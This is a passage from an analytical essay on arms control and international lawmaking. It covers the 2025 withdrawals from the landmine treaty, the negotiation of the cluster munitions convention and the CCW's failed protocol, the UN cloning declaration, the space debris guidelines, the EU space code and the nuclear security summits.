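| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

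The five states gave similar reasons. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. They wanted their armies to be free to use any weapon that might help defend the alliance's eastern border, and said they would still follow the laws of war on protecting civilians. Finland pointed to its long land border with Russia. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions.

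Ukraine's position is legally different because, under the treaty, a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. The United States had wanted easier terms on a similar point in Oslo. Ukraine announced on 29 June 2025 that it would withdraw, and military analysts said that mines could help slow Russian advances, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). In July Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not provide for. *Landmine Monitor* calls the suspension unlawful. It had also found increasing signs of Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, so the announcement seems partly to have acknowledged what some units were already doing.

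The treaty's defenders responded on military and legal grounds. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* quotes Mark Hiznay, an editor of *Landmine Monitor*, as saying that the five states had renounced their obligations "in a matter of months", while clearing the mines they might lay could take decades. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged governments to condemn the withdrawals and reject any suspension of the treaty's central obligations. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, advises making the security case as well, since a ban also keeps the weapons out of an enemy's hands.

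That advice is hard to apply here because the enemy is Russia, which has never accepted the ban. The military argument has also become harder for the ban's defenders to win. A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had affected the outcome. But in 2023, Russian minefields that mixed anti-tank and anti-personnel mines did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in the south.

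The legal argument is stronger. Governments wrote the treaty for wartime, when armies want to use mines, so if a party could suspend it when attacked, the ban would lapse just when it was meant to apply. A country that withdraws before fighting starts, as the five did, breaks no rule. Perhaps this is why defenders of the treaty have called the withdrawals damaging but the suspension illegal.

### Absent powers or a war next door

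The war in Ukraine explains the timing of the withdrawals much better than the decision to go ahead without the major military powers. All five countries that left border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they left after Russia had invaded Ukraine and mined large parts of it. China, Russia and the United States have been outside the treaty since 1997, yet no member left for more than 25 years, and Finland and Poland became full members in 2012.

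The war does not fully explain the withdrawals either. Norway also shares a land border with Russia, but its government criticised Finland's decision to leave and stayed in the treaty. Hungary, Moldova, Romania and Slovakia border Ukraine and have stayed too. The countries that left were mostly those whose armies were planning to stop a Russian ground invasion on their own territory. For them, the ban had become a one-sided sacrifice because Russia had not joined it, so Russia's absence does matter in combination with the threat of invasion.

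The American absence probably mattered less. If the Oslo conference had granted the exceptions and the United States had signed, Russia would still have been free to use mines. At most, the five found it easier to leave a treaty that their most important ally had never joined.

It is not clear that keeping the landmine negotiations in the CCW would have restrained Russia more. Russia is a party to Amended Protocol II, which lets an army lay millions of mines if it meets the protocol's conditions, and a stricter text would have needed Russia's consent. The countries that left the Ottawa treaty in 2025 and 2026 are still bound by the protocol, so the rules Russia accepted in 1996 are now the main limit on mines on both sides of their borders with Russia.

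Lebanon drew the opposite conclusion from war. It fought Israel in 2024 and has old minefields along its southern border, and it joined the treaty within months of the five withdrawals, even though Israel remains outside it.

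## Cluster munitions, 2001 to 2026

Four years after governments signed the landmine treaty, the CCW's members took up the other explosives that wars leave behind. Cluster munitions were the most contentious. These bombs, shells and rockets open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosive submunitions over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill people who disturb them years later.

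The main account of what followed is Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009). It is detailed and draws on more than 90 interviews, but it is sympathetic to the later campaign for a ban. Borrie had worked on disarmament for New Zealand and the ICRC. Norway, which led the campaign, paid for the research.

At a meeting in Nyon, Switzerland, in September 2000, the ICRC proposed banning the use of submunitions against military targets among civilians. Governments with large stocks replied that the weapons were useful. In December 2001 the CCW's review conference told an expert group, open to all parties, to "discuss ways and means" of dealing with explosive remnants of war in general. China and Pakistan then objected to the cost of making submunitions more reliable, while Russia and the United States said that existing law was enough.

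The parties were able to agree on cleaning up, and on 28 November 2003 they adopted Protocol V, which has rules on clearance, sharing information about what an army fired, and warning civilians. It contains nothing specific to cluster munitions or about how armies may use them, and its provisions on older contamination are voluntary. Two weeks earlier, campaigners had founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in The Hague. The Dutch foreign minister, whose diplomats were chairing the talks in Geneva, told them that "the world needs better cluster bombs".

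### Lebanon and the 2006 review conference

Israel used cluster munitions heavily in southern Lebanon in the last days of its war with Hizbullah in August 2006. Chris Clark, who ran the UN's mine clearance office there, flew to Geneva and showed CCW delegates pictures of submunitions in village centres, in trees and inside houses. Until then, the few governments that wanted a protocol had mostly thought it should require more reliable weapons and ban the use of cluster munitions in towns. Six of them then proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

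At the review conference in November, 25 states supported a Swedish declaration calling for a ban on cluster munitions that were, for example, unreliable or inaccurate. The European Union proposed a vaguer mandate, but Britain, then a member, undercut it with a text agreed with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The text provided for one more expert meeting on how existing law applied. The conference adopted it, and Norway announced that it would hold its own conference in Oslo to start work on a treaty.

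In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter argues that campaigners attend the CCW to recruit friendly governments rather than to persuade those with a veto. The cluster munitions case supports this, since the signatories of the Swedish declaration became the basis of Norway's guest list. Carpenter also writes that the cluster munitions campaigners left after a single failed attempt. They did leave after one failed attempt to get a mandate, but by then they had spent about six years in the CCW's discussions.

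### The coalition outgrows the CCW

Norway hoped about 30 governments would come to Oslo in February 2007, and 49 came. Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed away then and later. Britain, France and Germany attended, although all three held cluster munitions. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, particularly wanted Britain there because its presence made it harder to call the project anti-NATO. Every government there except Japan, Poland and Romania endorsed a declaration promising a treaty by the end of 2008 against cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Nobody defined the phrase, so governments with incompatible aims could accept it.

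According to Borrie's *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008), 68 states took part in Lima in May 2007 and 138 registered for Vienna that December, when the CCW had just over 100 parties. Many of the newcomers were African, Asian and Latin American countries, some of which had submunitions in their own fields and no seat in the CCW. Leaving a forum can produce a larger one, as it did here, although the biggest holders of the weapon were missing.

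The organisers kept control of the text. A declaration adopted in Wellington in February 2008 made their draft the basis for the final negotiation, as the Brussels declaration had done for landmines. A group made up mostly of US allies, known as the like-minded, wanted their own proposals to have equal standing. They feared that the last conference, in Dublin, might decide by vote, but the conference never needed to vote.

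### The definition

The treaty would ban whatever it defined as a cluster munition, so the definition mattered more than any other clause. The CCW's experts had spent years trying to separate acceptable submunitions from unacceptable ones by their claimed failure rates. The Oslo Process's draft instead covered every munition that releases explosive submunitions and left three blank spaces for exceptions, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to justify an exception for it. By the end of the Vienna meeting, exceptions for non-explosive submunitions such as flares and smoke filled two of the spaces.

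Several like-minded states wanted an exemption for weapons such as the M85, an Israeli-made submunition with versions designed to destroy themselves if they fail to explode on impact. Three specialists, working with Norwegian People's Aid and Norway's defence research establishment, compared test data with ground surveys in southern Lebanon. They concluded that the self-destruct mechanism did not make the weapon acceptable, which badly damaged the case for the exemption.

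The third exception agreed at the Dublin conference covers munitions that meet five conditions. They must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, find and attack a single target, destroy itself electronically if it fails, and have a battery or similar part that runs down and disarms it. The German SMArt 155 and French-Swedish BONUS artillery shells meet these conditions, but almost all the cluster munitions that armies had fired up to then do not. Some delegations wanted no exception. American officials later cited the two shells as evidence that the treaty did not ban all cluster munitions.

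### Article 21

The draft also forbade members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibited. American allies worried that their soldiers might serve beside Americans using cluster munitions. The United States, which was absent from Dublin, encouraged this worry. On 21 May 2008 Stephen Mull, a State Department official, said that under the draft no American warship could join members in peacekeeping or disaster relief, because most American units had such weapons in their inventory.

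Few delegates took this literally, but Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain still insisted on legal protection. Britain also wanted an explicit right to host non-members that did what the treaty banned, because American bases on British territory, such as Diego Garcia, probably stored the weapons. Many delegations considered this right a loophole, and the conference president, Irish diplomat Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, left it out of the final text. On 28 May Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all its cluster munitions, including a helicopter-fired type that British negotiators had fought to keep.

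Under Article 21, members and their soldiers may take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Members must try to discourage such use. They may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly ask for their use when the choice of munition is theirs alone. The article does not mention foreign stockpiles on a member's territory or weapons passing through it. Campaigners say the treaty forbids both, and by 2009 most governments that had taken a position agreed.

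The Cluster Munition Coalition called Article 21 the "only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text". The United States obtained this one article through its allies at the Dublin negotiations. It was a small concession, because the United States could have stopped the treaty in the CCW.

The convention was adopted by 107 governments on 30 May, fifteen months after the Oslo meeting. Corsi's *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation* reports that 94 had signed it by 4 December.

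### The CCW's rival protocol

Four months after the Oslo meeting, the United States announced that it now favoured negotiations on cluster munitions in the CCW, though it still did not favour a ban. That November the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal" that would balance military and humanitarian considerations. American allies in the Oslo Process welcomed this because it might bind countries with large stockpiles and gave the allies an alternative if the Dublin text proved too strict. Russia said it doubted there was a practical basis for negotiation. A working definition drafted in January 2008 filled one page and contained 40 disputed passages.

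Progress came only after the convention existed. Arms Control Today's *Work on Cluster Munitions Extended Again* describes the 2009 draft as allowing weapons that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded or had one of several safeguards. In 2010 a new chair, Jesus Domingo of the Philippines, added a ban on certain munitions made before 1980, but the resulting text was far weaker than the convention.

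| | Convention of 2008 | CCW draft of November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions made before 1980 | Banned | Banned |
| Newer munitions | Banned unless they meet all five conditions | Allowed with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent or one safeguard |
| Delay before the ban on use applies | None | Up to 12 years for newer munitions |
| Largest holders | Absent | Most of them prepared to accept the text |

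A state that chose the delay could keep using newer munitions that failed the standard. The revised text that the United Nations (2011) circulated on 23 November allowed this only to defend the state's territory or to honour existing security agreements, and only with a senior commander's approval. An earlier version had also covered a "threat of attack". Human Rights Watch (2011) objected that this seemed to permit cluster munitions whenever force itself was lawful.

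### For and against the weak rule

The American delegation argued that the protocol was the only way to bind the main producers and users. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reported that the ban on pre-1980 weapons alone would have covered more than two million American munitions. India said that the states affected held more than 85 per cent of the world's stocks, and Ukraine said the protocol would have outlawed over 60 per cent of its 700,000-ton stockpile. Israel's delegate said that states outside the convention had no specific limits on cluster munitions, so the protocol would have been a step forward for them.

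Opponents answered that the old munitions were obsolete and mostly awaiting disposal. The 1980 cut-off also had little to do with danger. *Arms Control Today* reported that Steffen Kongstad, who led Norway's delegation, cited findings by UN field organisations and non-governmental groups that 90 per cent of the victims were civilians, whatever year the weapon was made. The Arms Control Association's *Too Little, Too Late* objected to the failure-rate test because even the most modern cluster munitions fail more than 1 per cent of the time in the field. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian official, said the draft asked the convention's members for a "seal of approval for continued use".

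States already bound by the convention's ban opposed the protocol, even though it explicitly left their obligations alone, because they thought a second, weaker standard would make the weapon respectable again. France, which belonged to the convention but favoured the protocol, replied that a ceiling on emissions does not legitimise pollution below the ceiling. It also said that the convention must be fragile if a protocol could undermine it.

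### The last afternoon

The conference reached the draft protocol after 4.30 p.m. on Friday 25 November 2011. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) shows the United States trying to save it with late amendments. Some governments had complained that the text would authorise the use of cluster munitions, so the Americans offered to delete most of its references to use. After a 50-minute break, Costa Rica, speaking for itself and 49 other states, said that the protocol would no longer regulate any form of use and that there was no consensus. The president asked whether any party objected. Honduras expressed surprise at the question, and the conference dropped the protocol.

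Poland complained that the 50 states were not a majority, and Israel complained that some of them were not even parties to the CCW. A simple majority vote might have adopted the protocol. The consensus rule had kept a ban out of the CCW in 2006, and now it let the ban's supporters keep out a weaker text. Mexico had used consensus in the same way over landmines in the Conference on Disarmament. The objectors also already had a treaty banning cluster munitions, and states without one would have found a weak protocol harder to refuse.

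France's ambassador called the outcome a gamble that stigma alone would restrain the large holders. The later record suggests that the lost protocol was less valuable than its supporters claimed, but not worthless. States that support a text do not always join it, and the United States had taken fourteen years to join the laser protocol it helped to write. If the new protocol had taken three years to enter into force, as Protocol V did, the delay for newer munitions could have lasted until late 2026. Much of the use in Ukraine would have fallen within that period, and Russia, which claims to have annexed parts of Ukraine, could have said that it was defending its own territory.

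The strongest argument for the draft is the number of older munitions it would have covered. By 2023 the convention's members had destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. The draft's pre-1980 rule would have covered more than that in the United States alone. Opponents noted that American policy already matched or exceeded the draft, since it barred munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent after 2018. But the Pentagon abandoned that deadline in 2017, which would have been harder under a treaty obligation.

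### Transfers, use and Lithuania's withdrawal

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which cites the 2026 *Cluster Munition Monitor*, the campaign's annual survey. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) describes this as the second-highest total since the survey began. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and older remnants caused 117, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Ukraine accounted for at least 927.

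The convention has 112 parties, none of which has been confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008. Britain, now a party, fired them in Iraq in 2003, so the ban has probably changed what some armies do. It has restrained non-members less than its supporters hoped. In 2009 Borrie expected the stigma against the weapon to grow, and noted that Russia and Georgia had both at first denied using it in their war the year before. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used it.

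Governments outside the treaty also supply one another. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, and the United States and Türkiye have both recently disclosed plans for more transfers. Handicap International (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, and that North Korean cluster munitions have been found in Ukraine. There is also evidence of production in Poland and Romania, two of the three countries that declined to endorse the Oslo declaration.

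Lithuania, a NATO member, had supported both the Swedish declaration of 2006 and the Oslo declaration. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) records that its withdrawal from the convention took effect on 6 March 2025. No other state has left. Lithuania cited national security, as it did when it left the landmine treaty nine months later. The other four countries that left the landmine treaty had never joined the cluster munitions convention, so the single withdrawal makes support for the ban among the states nearest Russia look stronger than it is. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, joined in September 2025, bringing the number of states parties back to 112.

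## Human cloning, space and nuclear security, 2001 to 2016

Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions got their treaties by leaving a forum where any member could block them. Between 2001 and 2016, the sponsors of four other initiatives instead turned to the UN, or to bodies connected with it, to complete or continue work that was at very different stages. The space agencies that wanted to limit orbital debris brought guidelines they had already agreed, while France and Germany asked the General Assembly for a cloning treaty that nobody had drafted.

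| Subject | What the sponsors brought | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | A request for a narrow treaty, without a draft (2001) | A non-binding declaration on a divided vote (2005) |
| Space debris | Technical guidelines agreed by eleven space agencies (2003) | Shorter voluntary guidelines that the General Assembly endorsed (2007) |
| Conduct in space | A draft code by the European Union (2015) | No agreement, and no further negotiating session |
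| Nuclear security | Voluntary action plans from the last of four summits (2016) | Continued work in several bodies, and slower progress by 2020 |

### Human cloning

In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by replacing the nucleus of an egg cell with the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep. The technique could serve two purposes in humans. In reproductive cloning, doctors would implant the resulting embryo in a woman and let it develop into a baby. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo in the hope of growing tissue for patients. Both begin by creating an embryo, so governments that regard an embryo as a human life saw little reason to treat them differently.

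Two international texts already opposed reproductive cloning. UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation, declared in 1997 that states should not permit it, and in 1998 the Council of Europe opened a binding protocol against it for signature. The declaration had no legal force, and Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, counted only 23 ratifications of the protocol among the Council's 47 members. Arsanjani (2006), in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, recalls that the Italian embryologist Severino Antinori had meanwhile announced plans to clone a human being.

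France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Both had prohibited research cloning at home, but they left it out of the proposal because they expected a full ban to fail at the UN, according to *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group. The Center adds that they hoped a first treaty would set a precedent for harder questions in genetics.

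That December the General Assembly set up a committee open to every member state. Its first session, in February 2002, began with one day of evidence from five experts on genetics and bioethics. The governments then discussed a negotiating mandate but never agreed on one.

The United States, Spain and others wanted to ban research cloning too. They argued that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply that creating embryos for research was acceptable. Britain permitted such research and would not join a treaty that banned it. Some delegations suggested copying the Council of Europe's protocol, which leaves each country to define "human being" in its own law, but supporters of the full ban refused. According to a United Nations summary of a 2002 debate, Germany's representative warned that the wider proposal risked losing the chance to ban reproductive cloning at all.

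Ten of the states that sponsored the original resolution, including Italy, Portugal and Spain, later turned against its narrow approach. By autumn 2003 the Assembly's legal committee was considering two drafts. One, with 45 sponsors, called for a ban on all human cloning. The other, with 14, called for a ban on reproductive cloning and left research to be dealt with separately.

Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the subject for two years. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* gives the result as 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. All 14 sponsors of the narrow draft voted to postpone, as did France and Germany, but none of the 45 sponsors of the full ban did. A tie counts as a rejection, so one more vote against would have defeated the motion. The committee could then have voted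 on a mandate for the full ban. The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year.

More than sixty states sponsored the full ban in 2004. A majority could have instructed a committee to write a treaty, but could not have made it effective, because Britain, China and Japan could have declined to join. American politics was also shifting, and in November 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, against the policy of President Bush's administration. Later that month the two sides gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration, which the Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

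The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on governments to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government opposed to all cloning can read this as a total ban, while one that allows research cloning can argue that such research is compatible with human dignity. The operative paragraphs also mention genetic engineering, the exploitation of women and research funding for diseases such as HIV/AIDS, but they never mention reproductive cloning by name.

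Even the two original sponsors split. Germany voted for the declaration, while France voted against it, along with Britain, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The 84 members that voted in favour were fewer than half the total, although seven more delegations, including Russia's, said afterwards that they had meant to vote yes.

This outcome was even weaker than Underdal's law would suggest. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of cloning laws, reported that all countries agreed on banning reproductive cloning. The least enthusiastic governments would therefore have accepted a narrow treaty, but the keenest ones blocked it, without a formal veto, because they thought a partial ban was worse than none. The wider scope caused this outcome by turning a question on which governments agreed into one on which they could not compromise.

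Supporters of a treaty tried again at UNESCO, which has one bioethics committee of independent experts and another of government representatives. A working group of the experts recommended a convention in 2008, withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and returned to it in 2010. By then the expert committee thought binding law was essential, while the United States, Germany and Brazil preferred to keep the existing arrangements. One expert asked the German and Brazilian delegates why a treaty was premature in 2010 if it had been timely in 2001.

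In 2011 the experts also disagreed among themselves, and their chair opposed a vote because the committee had always worked by consensus. In 2015 government representatives were more favourable to a ban, but Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, found no practical progress by 2017.

The lack of a treaty may have done little harm so far. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's undated *Human Cloning Policies*, about 46 countries have formally banned human cloning. Scientists on both sides of the ethical argument mostly agree that trying to clone humans would be unsafe because cloning animals so often fails, and no scientist has credibly reported the birth of a cloned baby. The risk is greatest in countries without a law, which a treaty was supposed to help.

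### Space debris

Old satellites, spent rocket stages and their fragments stay in orbit and can destroy working spacecraft. In 1993 the main space agencies formed the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) to share research on the problem. According to *Space Debris Mitigation Standards*, published by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), an IADC working group began writing guidelines in October 1999, and the committee adopted them by consensus in October 2002. Its eleven members then included the agencies of the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and Europe, so the agencies that wrote the guidelines also launched most of the satellites.

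In its guidelines, the IADC (2002) asked operators not to release debris during normal operations, to avoid destroying spacecraft on purpose where the fragments would stay in orbit for a long time, and to estimate and limit the chance of collisions. It also asked them to empty fuel tanks and discharge batteries at the end of a mission, a step known as passivation, because leftover energy can make an abandoned spacecraft explode years later.

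Low Earth orbit, which extends up to 2,000 kilometres above the surface, is one of two regions that receive special protection. Thin air there gradually pulls objects down, and the IADC recommended 25 years as a reasonable limit on how long a dead spacecraft should remain. An operator can meet the limit by flying low from the start, moving the spacecraft into a lower orbit, or steering it into the atmosphere.

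The other region is the band around geostationary orbit, about 35,786 kilometres up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Air drag is negligible there, so operators must push old satellites higher. The minimum increase in the lowest point of the orbit is

235 km + (1000 × C × A/m),

where C measures how strongly sunlight pushes on the satellite, A is its area in square metres and m its mass in kilograms without fuel. The 235 kilometres consist of 200 to clear the protected band and 35 to allow for the pull of the Sun, Moon and Earth. For example, a satellite of 2,000 kilograms with an area of 40 square metres and a C of 1.5 would need 30 kilometres more, or 265 in all.

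The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) presented its proposed guidelines to a subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) in 2003. After governments commented, a working group rewrote the text. The subcommittee adopted it in February 2007, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. UN approval took almost five years, after the three years the space agencies had spent writing the guidelines.

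The UN version has seven guidelines on about three pages. UNOOSA's *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines* (2010) explains that COPUOS wanted general guidelines, without technical figures, that more countries could accept. COPUOS kept the main ideas of the IADC text, such as passivation and clearing both protected regions, but dropped the 25-year limit and the geostationary formula. Under the UN version, operators should only avoid the "long-term presence" of dead spacecraft in low orbit, so an operator whose satellite would take 40 years to come down could argue that this was not long-term. COPUOS also dropped the recommendation that each project write a debris plan and check itself against every guideline, and added that the guidelines are not legally binding and that some exceptions may be justified.

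The endorsement did little harm to the stricter standard. The UN text refers readers to the latest IADC guidelines for detail, and the agencies have kept revising them. Revision 4, which the IADC (2025) submitted to the same subcommittee, has a section on constellations, the large groups of satellites that hardly existed in 2002. National regulators could use the IADC's numbers while citing the UN for legitimacy.

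The guidelines did less to restrain armed forces. China's space agency belonged to the IADC, yet in January 2007, a month before the subcommittee adopted its text, the Chinese military destroyed an old weather satellite with a missile. The impact left thousands of fragments at an altitude where they stay in orbit for decades. Russia, whose space agency also belonged to the IADC, destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in November 2021.

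### Compliance with the debris guidelines

The European Space Agency (ESA) measures how well operators follow the guidelines. Its May 2026 report (ESA, 2026) separates spacecraft that air drag will remove within the limit from those whose operators must act. The ranges below give the lowest and highest yearly shares over roughly the last decade, and the trend is upward.

| Spacecraft whose operators had to act | Cleared within the 25-year limit | Cleared within a 5-year limit |
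|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit | 5 to 85% | 5 to 65% |
| Rocket stages in low orbit | 45 to 90% | 30 to 80% |

Operators of geostationary satellites must move them out of the geostationary band but have no time limit for doing so, and they succeeded in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. Among satellites in low orbit that finished their missions after 2020, 86 to 99 per cent of those under 1,000 kilograms were in orbits that met the 25-year limit without any action. Only 57 per cent of the heavier ones were set to leave within 25 years.

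Much of the improvement reflects the kind of satellites that companies now launch. Almost 90 per cent of constellation satellites meet the 25-year limit because they work in low orbits. Operators have commercial reasons to fly low, including shorter signal delays, so the guidelines cannot explain all of the improvement. They are a more likely cause of the rise in controlled re-entries of rocket stages, from 10 to over 65 per cent in a decade, because steering a stage down uses fuel. But ESA also links part of that rise to constellations, and nobody knows how many operators would have acted without the UN's endorsement.

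Regulators have since set shorter limits than the IADC's. The US Federal Communications Commission adopted a five-year limit in 2022, and ESA adopted one for its own projects in 2023, without either needing a new UN text.

Debris in orbit is still increasing. Companies and governments launched more than 4,000 satellites and other payloads in 2025, and in September ESA (2026) concluded that stopping the growth of debris would require removing objects already in orbit. Turnock (2026), in *From debris mitigation to orbital sustainability*, credits the system of expert guidelines, UN endorsement and national regulation with making debris control normal practice, but notes that collisions among existing objects would add debris even if launches stopped. The agencies wrote the guidelines in 2002 for new missions, and did not plan for thousands of new satellites a year or for cleaning up what earlier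 missions had left.

### The European Union's code for space

In 2006 the UN General Assembly asked governments for proposals to increase trust in space activities. The European Union responded the next year by proposing a voluntary code of conduct, and published drafts in 2008, 2010 and 2012, according to IDSA's *Decoding the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*, a book from an Indian defence institute. Signatories would have promised to give notice of risky manoeuvres, to avoid damaging other countries' satellites and to follow the UN debris guidelines.

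Governments outside Europe had little input into the first drafts. The EU began open consultations in 2012 and over the next two years held meetings in Vienna, Kyiv, Bangkok and Luxembourg, as well as seminars in Malaysia, Ethiopia, Mexico and Kazakhstan. Reaching Critical Will's *Negotiations on International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* records that the last consultation ended without firm conclusions, although many governments said they wanted to negotiate a final text.

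The EU invited every state to negotiate its draft in New York from 27 to 31 July 2015, and 109 attended. The talks took place at UN headquarters with help from the UN's disarmament office, but the EU had called them without a mandate from the General Assembly. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa said in a joint statement that such an instrument needed inclusive, consensus-based negotiations within the UN. Delegates also objected to the draft's reference to the right of self-defence, which critics thought might justify attacks on satellites.

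According to the chair's summary in the European Union's *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2015), participants amended the work programme at the start of the week. *Arms Control Today* reported that the new agenda included the process and the choice of venue, so participants spent part of the first formal negotiation on the code discussing whether it should be taking place. The meeting set no timetable for a final text.

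Jacek Bylica, the EU's disarmament envoy, told Arms Control Today that space security should not be "held hostage to political or procedural considerations" (*No End in Sight for Space Code*). In February 2016 an American official said only that the EU was still discussing its next steps. The EU never called another session. Meyer (2016), a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, listed the code among recent failures of space diplomacy.

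Some countries probably had other reasons for their procedural objections. Russia and China had their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States rejected, and a popular voluntary code would have weakened the case for that treaty. Brazil, India and South Africa had no rival draft, so their complaint that Europeans had written rules for everyone is harder to dismiss.

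The issue then moved to the UN, where a working group open to all members discussed responsible behaviour in space in 2022 and 2023. The group had the mandate the EU had lacked, but it ended without an agreed report after Russia objected.

### The nuclear security summits

The nuclear security summits tried to keep highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium away from terrorists. Barack Obama invited 47 countries to Washington in April 2010, and later summits were held in Seoul in 2012 and The Hague in 2014. The hosts chose the guests and left out Iran and North Korea. Russia stayed away from the last summit, held in Washington in 2016, which was attended by 52 countries and four international organisations, according to Arms Control Today's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*.

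The organisers let each leader bring promises about their own country, and let groups of countries sign joint pledges that others could ignore. They did not try to write a treaty, so no state could hold back the rest. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the last shipment left in March 2012. Japan agreed in 2014 to send hundreds of kilograms of uranium and plutonium from a research reactor to the United States, and finished in 2016.

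Obama told the final summit that governments had made about 260 commitments and carried out three-quarters of them. The participants had removed or secured more than 3.8 tonnes of nuclear material from over 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough, by American estimates, for more than 150 weapons. Some of these removals would have happened anyway, because the United States had been retrieving uranium from research reactors for years. The summits gave governments a deadline for reporting to other leaders.

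In the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), the participants declared the process over "in this format" and adopted five action plans, for the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Interpol, and two voluntary coalitions, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership, which funds security projects. They also wanted to keep their network of experts and include other states, and some set up a contact group of senior officials to follow up the work.

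Participants would carry out the five plans voluntarily, and the plans could not instruct the bodies they concerned. In the IAEA plan, for instance, governments promised to "advocate" that the agency continue its leading role and to raise the importance of nuclear security within it. They had to make that case to a membership three times the size of their own group, and many of those members care more about nuclear energy and medicine.

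NTI criticised the last summit for leaving out military material, which makes up more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable stock. It had recommended a modest joint statement on the subject, but several countries would not sign it. The participants also did not choose a forum for continuing the discussion. The Global Initiative, which the United States and Russia co-chaired, suspended its activities after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

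Commitments based on existing texts lasted better. At the Hague summit, 35 countries promised to put the IAEA's security recommendations into their national rules and to accept outside reviews. The IAEA circulated the promise to all its members, and China and India joined in 2016. The summits also encouraged governments to ratify a 2005 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. The amendment took effect in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit, and it binds its parties even without further summits.

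### Nuclear security after 2016

NTI's Nuclear Security Index, which began in 2012, scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material and counts those holding at least one kilogram of weapons-usable material. That number fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016 and 22 in 2018, and was still 22 in 2020 and 2023. In 2020 NTI found that improvement in countries' security had slowed markedly over two years. In 2023 it found that, for the first time since the index began, security had declined in the countries and areas with the largest stocks, and that eight countries had increased their holdings.

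The timing suggests that the end of the summits mattered. Governments no longer had a deadline for announcing progress, and officials found it harder to get a president's attention for a technical subject. Two more countries dropped off the list by 2018, which is consistent with this explanation because governments were still completing work they had promised earlier.

The summits are unlikely to explain the whole change, however. The material that was easiest to remove went first, and much of it was in small research reactors whose owners had little use for it. Most of what remained belonged to nuclear-armed states that intended to keep it. Russia, which had the largest stock, had ended most of its nuclear security cooperation with the United States by the end of 2014, while the summits were still running, and would probably have missed a fifth meeting. Later, the pandemic interrupted inspections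 and visits, and the war in Ukraine exposed nuclear plants to fighting. Stocks in countries such as India and Pakistan grew with their weapons programmes.

The end of the summits is therefore a plausible cause of part of the slowdown up to 2020, but a weak explanation for the decline reported in 2023. The leaders chose to stop meeting, and the IAEA had no power to make presidents compete with one another in public. The agency did not damage a working initiative by taking it over.

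### How complete the texts were

The four cases differ most clearly in whether specialists had finished a text before they took it to a wider forum. The debris guidelines were complete, and COPUOS removed their numbers but kept their substance. The cloning treaty had no text, so governments could argue from the first meeting about what it should cover. The nuclear security summits handed over tasks without agreed rules, except for the pledges and the treaty amendment that already had definite terms.

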